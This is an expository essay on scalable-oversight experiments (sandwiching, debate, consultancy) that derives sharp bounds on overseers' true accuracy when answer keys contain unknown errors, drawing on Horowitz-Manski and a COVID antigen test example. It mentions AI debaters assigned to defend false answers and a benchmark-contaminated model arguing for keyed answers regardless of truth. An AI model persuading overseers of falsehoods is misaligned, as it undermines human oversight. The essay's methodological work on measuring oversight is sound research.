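# Bounds and sensitivity analyses for AI oversight experiments whose answer keys contain an unknown share of errors

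## Oversight experiments and the errors in their answer keys

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Researchers study it with experiments in which an overseer, either a person or a weaker AI model, gives the final verdict on questions too hard to answer reliably alone, with help from a procedure called the protocol. The score (S) is the share of questions on which the overseer's verdict agrees with the answer key, a list of recorded answers. Researchers want to know the true accuracy (A), which is the share of questions on which the overseer is right, regardless of the answer in the key. If every key answer is right, S and A are equal. But real keys contain errors, and the key error rate (e), the share of questions whose key answer is wrong, is usually unknown. The score then only limits the true accuracy to a range, and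 how well it supports a claim such as "debate beats consultancy" depends on that range.

### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design, sandwiching, in 2021. It is named for the model's position between two groups, since the model is better at some task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice without consulting clinicians or medical literature.

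Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test of the proposal but left out the experts. They instead used the ready-made answer keys of two benchmarks (fixed question sets with recorded answers): MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension over stories of about 5,000 words. Participants who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored 75.4% on MMLU, against 57.2% for unassisted people and 65.6% for the best version of the model alone. Bowman and colleagues granted that they could measure success less precisely without experts. Relying on a fixed key also removes the chance for an expert to reconsider an unexpected answer and conclude that the participant had a point. Much later work also used fixed keys instead of experts, though *Steering LLMs via Scalable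 Interactive Oversight* (2026) retains a separate expert evaluator for the documents that non-expert users draw up with a model.

In a debate, two equally capable debaters defend opposing answers and the overseer picks one. The hope, which goes back to Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, in which a single consultant defends one answer, which is the keyed answer half of the time, and the overseer asks questions. The debaters and consultants could read the stories behind the questions and reveal short quotations to the overseers, who could not read the stories themselves. Overseers scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues,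 2024) used language models as the debaters and found the same ten-point gap for human overseers, who scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human overseers with models too and ran nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy across them, but outside the reading tasks its advantage over asking the overseer model directly was small or absent.

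Ordinary consultancy is a weak baseline because half of the time the consultant must argue for the answer that the key marks as wrong. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no published test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human overseers and a modern frontier model as consultant. Experiments still use ordinary consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human overseers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement.

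### Agreement with a key

Every percentage in those results is a score, meaning the share of verdicts that match the key. Suppose an overseer matches the key on eight of ten questions, and one of the ten key answers is wrong. The score is 80%, but the number of correct verdicts depends on how the overseer answered the question whose key answer is wrong. It is seven if the overseer matched the key on that question, nine if the overseer chose the correct option, and eight if the overseer chose another wrong option.

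Michael and colleagues are unusually open about this. Their instructions defined the overseer's job as finding the answer that the question's writer had designated as correct. They ranked overseers on a leaderboard by the probability each put on that answer, and told everyone how the questions had been written. They also showed participants the keyed answer after each debate, as Bowman and colleagues did after each question. These incentives give overseers a reason to learn how question writers think, including the mistakes they make, and overseers can raise their scores this way without getting closer to the truth. It is hard to tell how often this happened. Bowman and colleagues thought their questions were too varied for the feedback to teach participants anything reusable about the subject matter, but Michael and colleagues suspected that their debaters could sometimes guess the intended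 answer even when they believed it was false.

Careful selection of questions reduces errors in the answer key but doesn't eliminate them, because several annotators can make the same mistake. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the keyed answer and rated it unambiguous. Michael and colleagues also required unanimous annotators, but their debaters, who knew the whole story, called some of the keyed answers disputable or plainly wrong.

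### Four faults in a key

"The key is wrong" can mean any of four faults, and "true accuracy" is not equally well defined for all of them. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had fourteen experts re-annotate 5,700 MMLU questions using a scheme that distinguishes these faults.

The simplest error is a wrong mark, where one option is right but the key marks another. This happened when the source of a question gave B and MMLU recorded C. Defining true accuracy requires no further decision here, because the overseer either chose the right option or did not.

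Some multiple-choice questions have no correct option. Gema and colleagues suggest that this may happen when someone shortens a list of five options to four and drops the correct one. An overseer who must choose an option will then be wrong. True accuracy is still defined, but the question cannot distinguish a good overseer from a bad one. The analyst can keep the question, which makes 100% accuracy impossible; remove it, which changes the set of questions the finding covers; or give credit for the least bad option, which requires someone to rank the options.

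Sometimes several options are right. One formal-logic question in MMLU treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. The analyst must choose between crediting any right option and crediting only the best one, and practice differs. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) counts it as an answer-key error when "another option is more correct", so a keyed answer could be defensible and still fail. If any right option earns credit, a key that marks only one of two right options is incomplete, and an overseer who picks the other loses a point. True accuracy on such questions is therefore at least as high as the score.

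The hardest case is a question with no settled answer. MMLU's professional law questions assume United States law without always stating the jurisdiction. Two reputable data sources give conflicting answers to a question about how corrupt people thought political parties were in Ethiopia in 2013. Without the jurisdiction or the source, such questions have no single correct answer. The analyst can stipulate a reading, drop the question, or, as Michael and colleagues did, treat the answer the question's writer intended as the truth. With this last option, score and true accuracy coincide almost by definition, but the experiment measures how well overseers recover the writer's intention. That seems a fair way to study debate as a game, but it is a weaker basis for claims about finding the truth. Michael and colleagues noted that a deployed system would have to resolve ambiguity from the user's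 situation and purposes.

Overseers can disagree about a question that has a settled answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 and scored both groups against one factual standard. Using one standard makes sense as long as it is correct.

The frequency of each fault varies between answer keys. In an audit of Arabic benchmarks, *Jais 3* (2026) attributes about half of the removed items to a wrong keyed answer, 12% to several correct options, 9% to no correct option and 7% to missing context. These shares are hard to generalize to other keys because the audit covered only items that at least one strong model had failed, so an item on which every model matched a wrong key was never reviewed.

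An analyst who wants to postpone these decisions can count all four faults as key errors. On any single question, the original score and the score under any later ruling on the truth are each zero or one, so they differ by at most one. The resulting range contains the true accuracy under every ruling, though it is wider than necessary for questions where the fault can shift the score in only one direction.

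Ambiguous questions can account for a large part of what an experiment records as overseer error. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues read 24 debate transcripts in which their strongest overseer, Gemini 1.5 Pro (since superseded), disagreed with the answer key. Twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. Six of those 12 errors were on naturally ambiguous questions, where the debater arguing against the keyed answer won with a reading that supported the other answer. Of the remaining six, two resulted from poor debating for the keyed answer, two from an inattentive overseer, one from faulty logic and one from a point that nobody could settle without outside information. The other 12 transcripts came from PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic logic puzzles whose answers follow from stated axioms, and 11 of those 12 errors were the overseer's own logical mistakes.

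The contrast makes sense, since a key derived from axioms leaves little room for dispute. But the review covered only verdicts that disagreed with the key. It missed any ambiguous questions on which the overseer happened to match the key, so it can't be used to estimate how many TruthfulQA questions are ambiguous.

### When both debaters defend false answers

Reducing a question to two answers for a debate can remove the right answer when the key is wrong. Many of the source benchmarks offer four options, which experimenters cut to two. Kenton and colleagues generally kept the keyed answer and one other option chosen at random. Suppose the key is wrong and one of the other three options is right. The random draw picks the right option one time in three. Two times in three, both debaters defend false answers and the overseer cannot be right, but the experiment still counts the verdict as correct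 whenever the debater for the keyed answer wins. Kenton and colleagues do not draw this conclusion or do this arithmetic, but both follow from how they built the questions.

Michael et al. and Khan et al. paired the keyed answer with the best distractor, the supposedly wrong option that looked most plausible. When the key is wrong, this pairing probably leaves out the right answer less often, since an option that is in fact right should look plausible to annotators. But if the right answer is included, the debater defending it is assigned the dishonest role, and an overseer who is convinced by that debater is marked wrong.

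Two free-standing statements can both be false, whereas the two answers to a clear yes-or-no question cannot. Carro and colleagues wrote their own pairs of statements, one meant to be true and the other false. One pair describes American policy on supersonic aircraft as either exploratory research or a restraint on an existing market. If the researchers had got the history wrong, both descriptions could be false.

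Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, designed their experiment in a way that avoids the difficulty. One model proposes a solution, a critic is free to agree or disagree, and the overseer rules only on whether the solution is correct. One of the two possible verdicts is always right, even when the answer key is wrong. They also chose code and logic tasks that a program can check, because they found most available benchmarks either saturated or "noisily labeled".

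### Three responses to an unknown error rate

Researchers cannot always switch to tasks with a cleaner key, and even a corrected key may have an unknown error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a benchmark on long documents, corrects questions that one system answered confidently but was marked wrong on. This method finds errors efficiently but leaves the overall error rate unmeasured. According to the revision's documentation, that rate is still unknown, and there are about 95 entries where a capable system's answer differs from the key but nobody could prove the key wrong.

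Researchers usually ignore the problem and report the score as "accuracy". This does no harm if the key has few errors compared with the size of the effect, or if the errors shift both protocols equally, but neither condition is safe to assume. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty questions from MMLU's virology subject, one model rose from 16th place to first. Virology is an extreme case, since more than half of the sampled questions were faulty and the leading models had been within a few points of each other. Errors may also affect the two protocols unequally. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the mistaken debate verdicts to bad questions, against 4% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts. Judging roughly from their sample sizes, that is about three cases against one, too few to establish a difference or rule one out.

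A latent-class model treats the true answer as hidden and estimates the error rates of all sources together, including the key's. If each question has two possible answers and there are three sources (the key, the overseer under one protocol and the overseer under another), the sources can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. If the three sources err independently given the true answer, the model has seven unknowns: how often the first answer is the true one, and two error rates for each source. The data will then generally yield a single estimate of each unknown. With only the key and the overseer under one protocol, there are three numbers for five unknowns and no unique solution.

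This method relies entirely on the independence assumption, which is doubtful here. A misleading question can lead the person who wrote the key and the overseer to the same wrong answer. The model then treats their shared error as correct, which makes the key look more accurate than it is. The data in this case cannot reveal the failure, because the model estimates seven unknowns from only seven numbers, so none are left to test the assumption.

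The remaining response is to report a range, an approach econometricians call partial identification. The analyst states the data and any assumptions worth making, then reports every value of the unknown quantity that fits both, which is the identified range. For the overseer with eight matches in ten and one wrong key answer, the possible values are 70%, 80% and 90%, and an analyst who knows nothing more cannot narrow them further. Another assumption may remove some of the values, and a reader who rejects it can put them back. Collecting more questions would not narrow the range. With ten thousand questions, the same match rate and an unidentified tenth of the key still wrong, it would still run from 70% to 90%.

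*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, prints a single corrected estimate and a range side by side. One annotator checked the labels, and control images with known labels revealed the annotator's own error rates. If the annotator calls a share p_obs of the labels wrong, the corrected share is

p = (p_obs − f_w) / (1 − f_w − f_c),

where f_w is the share of right labels that the annotator calls wrong and f_c the share of wrong labels that the annotator accepts. The controls gave 0% and 29%, so an observed 10%, to take a round figure, would become about 14%. But the 29% rests on only 14 control labels. The accompanying bounds count every unclear answer first as a correct label and then as a wrong one. They require no guess about the unclear answers, and where many answers are unclear they are wide.

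### A running example

An invented experiment illustrates the problem. It has 200 questions, each with four options and exactly one right answer, and it records one verdict per question under each of two protocols. Protocol 1 scores 80% and protocol 2 scores 70%. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both found the same ten-point gap between debate and consultancy with human overseers.

| Verdicts compared with the key | Questions | If the key is right | If the key is wrong |
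|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 120 | Both right | Both wrong |
| Only protocol 1 matches | 40 | Only protocol 1 right | Protocol 1 wrong, protocol 2 right or wrong |
| Only protocol 2 matches | 20 | Only protocol 2 right | Protocol 2 wrong, protocol 1 right or wrong |
| Neither matches | 20 | Both wrong | Both, one or neither right |

Protocol 1 matches the key on 120 + 40 = 160 questions and protocol 2 on 120 + 20 = 140. The experimenter sees only the counts in the second column. Which of the last two columns applies to a given question depends on which key answers are wrong, and the experimenter cannot tell this from the scores.

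Some experiments cannot provide even these four counts. Bowman and colleagues gave their assisted and unassisted participants different samples of 100 questions, and Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates but only 96 human consultancies. From the two scores alone, the number of questions on which both protocols match the key could be anywhere from 100 to 140.

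## The range of true accuracy for a single overseer

Only questions with a wrong key answer can make the score differ from the true accuracy. Sorting the questions by whether the key is right and whether the overseer agrees with it shows how large that difference can be. We assume for now that each question has exactly one right answer and that the overseer could have chosen it.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
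|---|---|---|
| Overseer agrees with the key | Overseer right | Overseer wrong (share m) |
| Overseer disagrees with the key | Overseer wrong | Overseer right (share c), or wrong with some other answer |

Here m is the share of all questions on which the overseer gives the key's wrong answer, and c is the share on which the overseer is right and the key is wrong. The score is the sum of the top row. The true accuracy is the top-left cell plus c. Both sums contain the top-left cell, so

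A = S − m + c.

Key gain (g) expresses the same gap relative to the wrongly keyed questions. It is the share of them on which the overseer gives the key's wrong answer minus the share on which the overseer is right, which makes it (m − c)/e. Substituting gives

A = S − e·g.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 key answers in the invented experiment are wrong. Under protocol 1, the overseer matched the key on 160 questions. Suppose 12 of those matches were on wrongly keyed questions, and that on the other eight wrongly keyed questions the overseer was right five times and chose a third option three times. Then g = (12 − 5)/20 = 0.35, and A = 80% − 10% × 0.35 = 76.5%, or 153 questions. Counting directly also gives 160 − 12 + 5 = 153.

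The identity is simple arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the errors in the key. The experimenter knows the score and may have some idea of e, but calculating g requires the true answers to the questions where the key is wrong. An analyst who knows nothing about g has to allow every value from −1 (the overseer is right on every wrongly keyed question) to 1 (the overseer repeats every mistake in the key). With S = 80% and e = 10%, true accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Each percentage point of key error widens the range by two points, one at each end.

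### When the error rate is exact

Some values of g are impossible when the score is very high. An overseer who scores 97% disagrees with the key on only three questions in 100. If ten of the 100 key answers are wrong, the overseer must have matched at least seven of them, and those seven verdicts are mistakes. In the best case, all three disagreements fall on wrongly keyed questions and the overseer is right on each, so 93 verdicts are correct. In the worst case, the overseer matched all ten wrong answers and the three disagreements are mistakes on correctly keyed questions, so 87 verdicts are correct. The true accuracy therefore lies between 87% and 93%, and cannot be the 97% that the experiment would normally report.

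The general formulas follow from the limits on m. It cannot exceed e or S. It also has a minimum, because the disagreements on wrongly keyed questions (e − m) cannot outnumber all the disagreements (1 − S), so m is at least S + e − 1. The best case for the overseer combines the smallest possible m with a right answer on every other wrongly keyed question. Then c = e − m and A = S + e − 2m. If m can be zero, this is S + e. If m has to be at least S + e − 1, it is 2 − S − e. Hence

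upper end = the smaller of S + e and 2 − S − e.

In the worst case the overseer matches as many wrong key answers as possible and is never right on the rest:

lower end = S − e, or 0 if e is larger than S.

When each question has only two possible answers, one of them right, an overseer who disagrees with a wrong key must be right, so c always equals e − m. The lower end of the range then becomes the absolute value of S − e. This changes the result only when the key error rate exceeds the score. If an overseer scores 30% on 100 questions and 40 of the key's answers are wrong, the overseer can have matched at most 30 of those 40. The overseer must have picked the right answer on at least the other ten, so true accuracy is at least 10%. With several options, the lower end would be zero.

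These ranges are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or more assumptions. Moving m and c gradually from their worst-case to their best-case values produces every accuracy between the two ends. At each step, the four cells can be filled in so that they still add up to the observed score and the stated error rate. An experimenter who saw only the score could not tell these ways of filling the cells apart.

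The score falls outside the range of possible true accuracy when 2 − S − e is less than S, which happens when the key's error rate is more than twice the overseer's rate of disagreement with the key. This requires an error rate above 6% at a score of 97%, and above 40% at a score of 80%. The effect therefore matters mainly for overseers with high scores, where a researcher might be tempted to treat the last few points as real differences in ability.

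The two-option formula assumes that one of the two answers in a debate is right. With the random pairing that Kenton and colleagues generally used, when the key is wrong, the right answer is one of the two only one time in three, so c can reach only about a third of e. As an illustration, with a score of 80% and a key error rate of exactly 10%, true accuracy would range from 70% to about 83%, instead of up to 90%. Kenton and colleagues report no such range. When a key contains errors, an overseer's true accuracy can therefore be further below the score than above it.

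### When there is only a maximum

Few experimenters know e exactly. More often they can defend a ceiling L, such as "no more than 10% of these answers are wrong". The range then has to include every accuracy that fits any error rate from zero up to L, so it runs from S − L to S + L, cut off at 0 and 1. An overseer with a high enough score could be perfect if all its disagreements with the key fell on errors in the key. This version of the range does not depend on the number of answer options.

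| Score | Key error rate | Range of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | exactly 10% | 70% to 90% |
| 80% | at most 10% | 70% to 90% |
| 97% | exactly 10% | 87% to 93% |
| 97% | between 5% and 10% | 87% to 98% |
| 97% | at most 10% | 87% to 100% |

Whether the 10% error rate is exact or a ceiling makes no difference at a score of 80%, but it matters a good deal at 97%. If it is a ceiling, the true error rate could be 3%, and an overseer who scored 97% could have answered every question correctly, disagreeing with the key only where it was wrong. A floor of 5% on the error rate would rule out perfect accuracy at that score. With a ceiling and no floor, the range of true accuracy always includes the measured score, since the key might contain no errors.

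The same arithmetic applies to the 88% that human overseers scored in the debates run by Khan and colleagues. If no more than 5% of the answer key were wrong, the overseers' true accuracy would lie between 83% and 93%. Khan and colleagues give neither the 5% nor the range, which are only illustrations. The real error rate may be lower because the questions had passed a strict filter.

The bound for a maximum error rate is a standard result in econometrics. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived it for any data set in which an unknown part of the records is unreliable, and published the work in revised form as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). In their set-up every unit has a value of interest, y₁, and a second value, y₀, which may have nothing to do with it. An indicator z, which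 the analyst never sees, determines which of the two enters the record:

y = y₀(1 − z) + y₁z.

The record is sound when z = 1 and erroneous when z = 0. The analyst knows only that the probability of an erroneous record, p, is at most λ, where λ < 1. Errors may depend on the true values in any way, a case that Horowitz and Manski call corrupted sampling. The same set-up applies to an oversight experiment.

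| Horowitz and Manski | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| y₁, the value of interest | Whether the overseer is right |
| y₀, the value in an erroneous record | Whether the overseer matches a faulty key answer |
| z, which value enters the record | Whether the key answer is sound |
| y, the recorded value | Whether the overseer matches the key |
| λ, the ceiling on p | L, the ceiling on the key error rate |

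If an event has probability Q in the recorded data, its true probability lies between Q − λ and Q + λ, cut off at 0 and 1. To see the two steps of the proof, suppose the overseer scores 80%, λ is 10%, and the full 10% of key answers are faulty. First, matches on faulty questions could account for zero to ten of the 80 points, so correct verdicts on sound questions contribute 70 to 80 points. Second, the overseer could have been right on any share of the faulty questions, which adds zero to ten points. True accuracy therefore lies between 70% and 90%, and a smaller share of faulty answers gives a range inside this one. Under contaminated sampling, where errors in the key are independent of whether the overseer was right, the analyst could skip the second step and would get a narrower range.

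Horowitz and Manski apply the bound to household incomes in the United States in 1989. Of the 60,000 households in the survey's sampling frame, about 4.5% gave no interview, and about 8% of the people in the interviewed households gave incomplete income data. The Census Bureau filled the gaps with imputed incomes, so up to 12.1% of households could have an imputed figure. In the published data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If every household had reported its income, the share would have been between 39.4% and 63.6%. This range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumptions about how good the Bureau's imputations were.

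Horowitz and Manski's errors differ from key errors in the strict sense because an imputed income can happen to be correct. Knowing that exactly 10% of records are imputed does not establish that 10% are false, so their bound is the same whether p is known exactly or only has a ceiling. An overseer who matches a wrong key answer must be wrong, because that answer is false by definition. Knowing this lowers the upper end of the range from 100% to 93% in the example with a score of 97%.

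An analyst with an exact error rate therefore needs to know which answers were counted as errors. If a review finds that 10% of key answers are plainly wrong, the narrower range applies. If the 10% also includes ambiguous questions and questions with several right options, an overseer who matches the key on one of them may still be right, and only the wider range of 87% to 100% is safe. The wider range is also needed if the 10% includes a batch of answers from an annotator who turns out to have been guessing, since some guesses will have been right.

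Reporting a range requires the researcher to choose L, the ceiling on the error rate, whereas reporting the score alone does not. Horowitz and Manski answer this objection by arguing that without a ceiling nobody can judge how far the reported figure is from the truth, and that with one, the single figure adds no information to the range. This seems right, though the choice of L remains a matter of judgement. A reader who prefers a different ceiling can quickly recalculate the range.

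Without a ceiling on the share of the key that is wrong, the score puts no limits on true accuracy. A score of 80% could come from a perfect overseer if exactly a fifth of the key is wrong, or from an overseer who is never right if four-fifths of it is wrong. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a similar result for language models that label items with unknown true labels. Without outside knowledge of the models' accuracy, their answers are consistent with any share of positive items from 0% to 100%.

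Deriving a range by hand becomes tedious as the assumptions multiply. Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, show that a computer can do it by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints on other sums. For a single overseer there are five unknown shares: the four cells of the table, with the bottom-right cell split into right and wrong verdicts. None can be negative, all five add up to one, the two cells in the top row add up to S, and the shares in the wrong-key column add up to no more than L. Maximising and minimising A under these constraints again gives S + L and S − L, with the same cuts at 0 and 1. The range is sharp because A can take every value in it. Each new assumption of this form adds one constraint to the program, so an analyst can easily add or drop assumptions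 to see how much each one changes the range.

### Separate error rates for yes-or-no verdicts

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake that may do very different amounts of harm. When an overseer judges whether a proposed solution is correct, as in the experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, approving a flawed solution is usually worse than rejecting a sound one. Diagnostic testing has long tracked the two separately, using sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of truly correct solutions that the overseer approves, and specificity is the share of truly flawed solutions that the overseer rejects.

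Medical researchers also work with imperfect answer keys. They judge a new test against a reference test that itself makes errors, so the resulting "apparent" sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with the reference. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the sharp range for the true values. Let t be the new test's verdict, r the reference's verdict and y the truth, each equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The analyst knows how often each combination of t and r occurs, and knows or assumes the reference's sensitivity s₁ and specificity s₀. These must add up to more than one, since otherwise the reference would be no better than chance.

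The known error rates of the reference give the true share of positive cases:

P(y = 1) = (P(r = 1) + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1).

From this share and the two error rates, the analyst can calculate how many cases are truly positive among those the reference labels positive and among those it labels negative. The analyst still doesn't know how often the new test's results match the truth within each group.

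Obradović uses the Fréchet bounds here, which limit the overlap of two groups when only their sizes are known. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct and an overseer approves 90 of the 100, it must have approved at least 80 of the correct ones, because it left only ten solutions unapproved. It can have approved at most 90 correct ones, because only 90 exist. In general, the overlap is at least the sum of the two sizes minus the total, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of the two sizes.

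Obradović's Proposition 1 applies this separately to the cases that the reference calls positive and those that it calls negative, adds the two results, and divides by the share of true positives. For sensitivity the ends are

lower end = [max(0, P(t=1, r=1) − P(r=1, y=0)) + max(0, P(r=0, y=1) − P(t=0, r=0))] / P(y=1),

upper end = [min(P(t=1, r=1), P(r=1, y=1)) + min(P(t=1, r=0), P(r=0, y=1))] / P(y=1).

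The expressions for specificity are the same with the zeros and ones exchanged.

Obradović's numerical example can be restated for an overseer who checks 200 solutions. The key marks 100 of them as correct and 100 as flawed. The overseer approves 90 of the first group and rejects 90 of the second. The key has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so the formula for the share of positives gives 100 truly correct solutions, of which the key marks 90 as correct and ten as flawed. Among the 100 solutions marked correct, 90 are truly correct and the overseer approves 90, so the overseer approves 80 to 90 of the truly correct ones. Among the 100 marked flawed, ten are truly correct and the overseer approves ten, so the overseer approves zero to ten of the truly correct ones. The overseer therefore approves between 80 and 100 of the 100 truly correct solutions, a sensitivity of 80% to 100%, and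 specificity has the same range by symmetry.

Even with its errors, the answer key narrows the range of possible sensitivities in this example. Without it, an analyst who knew only that half the solutions were correct and that the overseer approved half of them could not rule out any sensitivity from 0% to 100%.

Sensitivity and specificity also move together. The overseer's total number of approvals is fixed, so each additional approval of a correct solution means one fewer approval of a flawed one. The possible pairs in the example run along a straight line from 80% on both measures to 100% on both, and an overseer with 80% sensitivity and 100% specificity would not fit the data. If the analyst knows the reference's error rates only approximately, Obradović computes the range for every plausible pair of rates and takes the union of the results, the same step used above to go from an exact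 key error rate to a ceiling.

### The COVID antigen test

Obradović applies the method to BinaxNOW, Abbott's rapid COVID-19 antigen test. In the study behind its US emergency authorisation, 460 people with recent symptoms took both the antigen test and a PCR test, which served as the reference.

| | PCR positive | PCR negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antigen positive | 99 | 5 |
| Antigen negative | 18 | 338 |

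The antigen test missed 18 of the 117 people with a positive PCR result, an apparent false negative rate of 15.4%. But PCR tests also miss infections, for example when a swab picks up no virus. Obradović draws on earlier studies of patients who tested negative at first and positive soon afterwards, and assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive.

The 117 positive results are then 90% of the infections, so 130 people in the study were infected and PCR missed 13 of them. Those 13 are among the 343 people with a negative PCR result. Only five of the 343 had a positive antigen test, so the antigen test caught at most five of the 13 and perhaps none. It therefore caught between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections and missed between 20% and 24%. Obradović reports the range as 20% to 23.9%. He also assumes that the antigen test tends to miss the same infections as PCR,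 but with these counts that assumption doesn't change the range.

The apparent rate of 15.4% lies outside the range because it leaves out the 13 infections that PCR missed, and the antigen test did badly on those even in the best case. This mattered because the American regulator had asked for an estimated sensitivity of at least 80%, and the test's true sensitivity reaches 80% only at the top of its range. The result depends on the assumption that PCR detected 90% of infections. If PCR detected only 80%, the same counts would put the false negative rate between about 29% and 32%.

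Obradović does not report overall accuracy, but the counts allow a comparison with the simpler formula. The two tests agreed on 437 of 460 people, a score of 95.0%, and 13 reference results were wrong, an error rate of 2.8%. From these two figures alone, true accuracy could be anything from 92.2% to 97.8%. Knowing that all 13 errors are false negatives lowers the upper end to 94.3%, because only five people had a negative PCR result and a positive antigen test, so the antigen test was also wrong for at least eight of the 13. With the direction of the errors known, the 95.0% score is above the possible range for true accuracy, even though the error rate is low.

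The same could happen in an oversight experiment. Suppose the key for a set of coding problems comes from test programs that sometimes pass a faulty solution but never fail a sound one. All the errors in the key are then wrong approvals. The number of solutions that the key approves but the overseer rejected is an upper limit on how many of those errors the overseer caught.

### Why an overseer can be better than the key

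A study that treats the key as the truth cannot show that an overseer is more accurate than the key, because every disagreement counts as the overseer's mistake. Obradović notes that the American guidance on diagnostic tests accepts that a conventional study can never show a new test to be better than its reference, even if it is. In the example with 200 solutions, the key is right 90% of the time, but the overseer may be right every time.

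Whether the overseer is more accurate than the key depends only on the questions where they disagree, because where they agree they are either both right or both wrong. A disagreement favors the overseer if the overseer is right and the key if the key is right. The key's accuracy is 1 − e. Comparing this with the upper end of the overseer's range shows that an overseer who scores below 100% can be more accurate than the key whenever S is greater than 1 − 2e. With a key error rate of 10%, an overseer who scores 85% could be right on as many as 95% of questions, compared with 90% for the key. The overseer under protocol 1, who scores 80%, could at best match the key's accuracy.

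However, the score can never prove that the overseer is more accurate than the key. When the overseer scores above the key error rate, the lower end of the range is S − e, which exceeds the key's accuracy of 1 − e only if S is above 100%. To find out which is more accurate, someone more reliable than both has to re-check the questions on which they disagree. Under protocol 1, there are 40 of these among the 200 questions. The other 160 don't need re-checking for this comparison, but they still matter for the overseer's own accuracy, because the overseer and the key may have made the same mistake on some of them.

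## Assumptions about shared mistakes that narrow the range

An overseer who scores 80% against a key with exactly 10% wrong answers has a true accuracy between 70% and 90%. The whole width of that range comes from one unknown, the key gain g, so an analyst can narrow it only by making an assumption about what overseers do on the wrongly keyed questions. When each question has two possible answers, one of them right, g depends on a single figure: the repeat rate r, the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the overseer gives the key's wrong answer. The overseer is right on the rest, so g = r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1, and

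A = S − e(2r − 1) = 90% − 20% × r.

True accuracy falls by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in the repeat rate. An analyst who believed that overseers repeat between 30% and 60% of the key's mistakes would therefore report a true accuracy of 78% to 84%. Few analysts could defend such figures before anyone has re-checked the key. Statisticians have more often used assumptions that don't require them, and these lead to very different results.

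### When overseers repeat the key's mistakes

Obradović formalizes an idea that medical researchers had long used loosely, and calls it the "tendency to wrongly agree". Under this assumption, when the reference test is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to be right. In an oversight experiment, overseers would give the key's wrong answer at least as often as the right one on wrongly keyed questions. Then m is at least as large as c, g is at least zero, and true accuracy cannot exceed the score, so the range narrows to 70% to 80%. True accuracy is 80% if overseers give the key's answer and the right answer equally often on those questions, and 70% if they repeat every mistake in the key.

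An overseer may tend to repeat the key's errors on truly correct solutions but not on truly flawed ones, or the reverse, so Obradović defines the tendency separately for each. In the earlier example, the overseer checks 200 solutions, of which 100 are truly correct, and the key has 90% sensitivity and specificity. With no assumption about shared mistakes, the overseer approved between 80 and 100 of the truly correct solutions. The key marks ten of the truly correct solutions as flawed. If the tendency holds for truly correct solutions, the overseer approved at most five of those ten, so the maximum falls to 95. If it also holds for truly flawed solutions, the overseer approved at least five of the ten that the key marks as correct. The overseer approved 90 solutions that the key marks as correct, so at most 85 of them were truly correct, and the maximum falls to 90. The minimum stays at 80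 because the overseer already repeats every error in that case.

In medicine, the argument for the assumption is that two tests can err for the same physical reason. PCR rarely misses virus that is on the swab, so a false negative usually means the swab picked up none. An antigen test on a swab from the same place will then probably miss the infection too. Similarly, a patient with a viral sore throat who happens to carry streptococci can test falsely positive on both a culture and a rapid test.

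The nearest equivalent in an oversight experiment is a misleading question. Whether such questions are the usual cause depends on how the errors got into the key. If someone copied B as C, the overseer has no particular reason to choose C, so a competent overseer will usually be right and g will be well below zero. If the question's writer believed a popular misconception, the overseer may well believe it too. A requirement that annotators be unanimous, like the one Khan and colleagues used, should remove copying slips and leave the errors that fooled several careful readers, so it probably lowers e and raises g.

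AI assistance could raise or lower g. A model whose training text included a benchmark and its answers may argue for the keyed answer whether or not it is true. Debate, however, is meant to lead overseers to the truth on questions that would otherwise mislead them. A researcher who thinks it does should expect g to be negative for debate, so assuming the opposite would be odd. That assumption is at least cautious for anyone claiming high accuracy, since it never puts true accuracy above the score.

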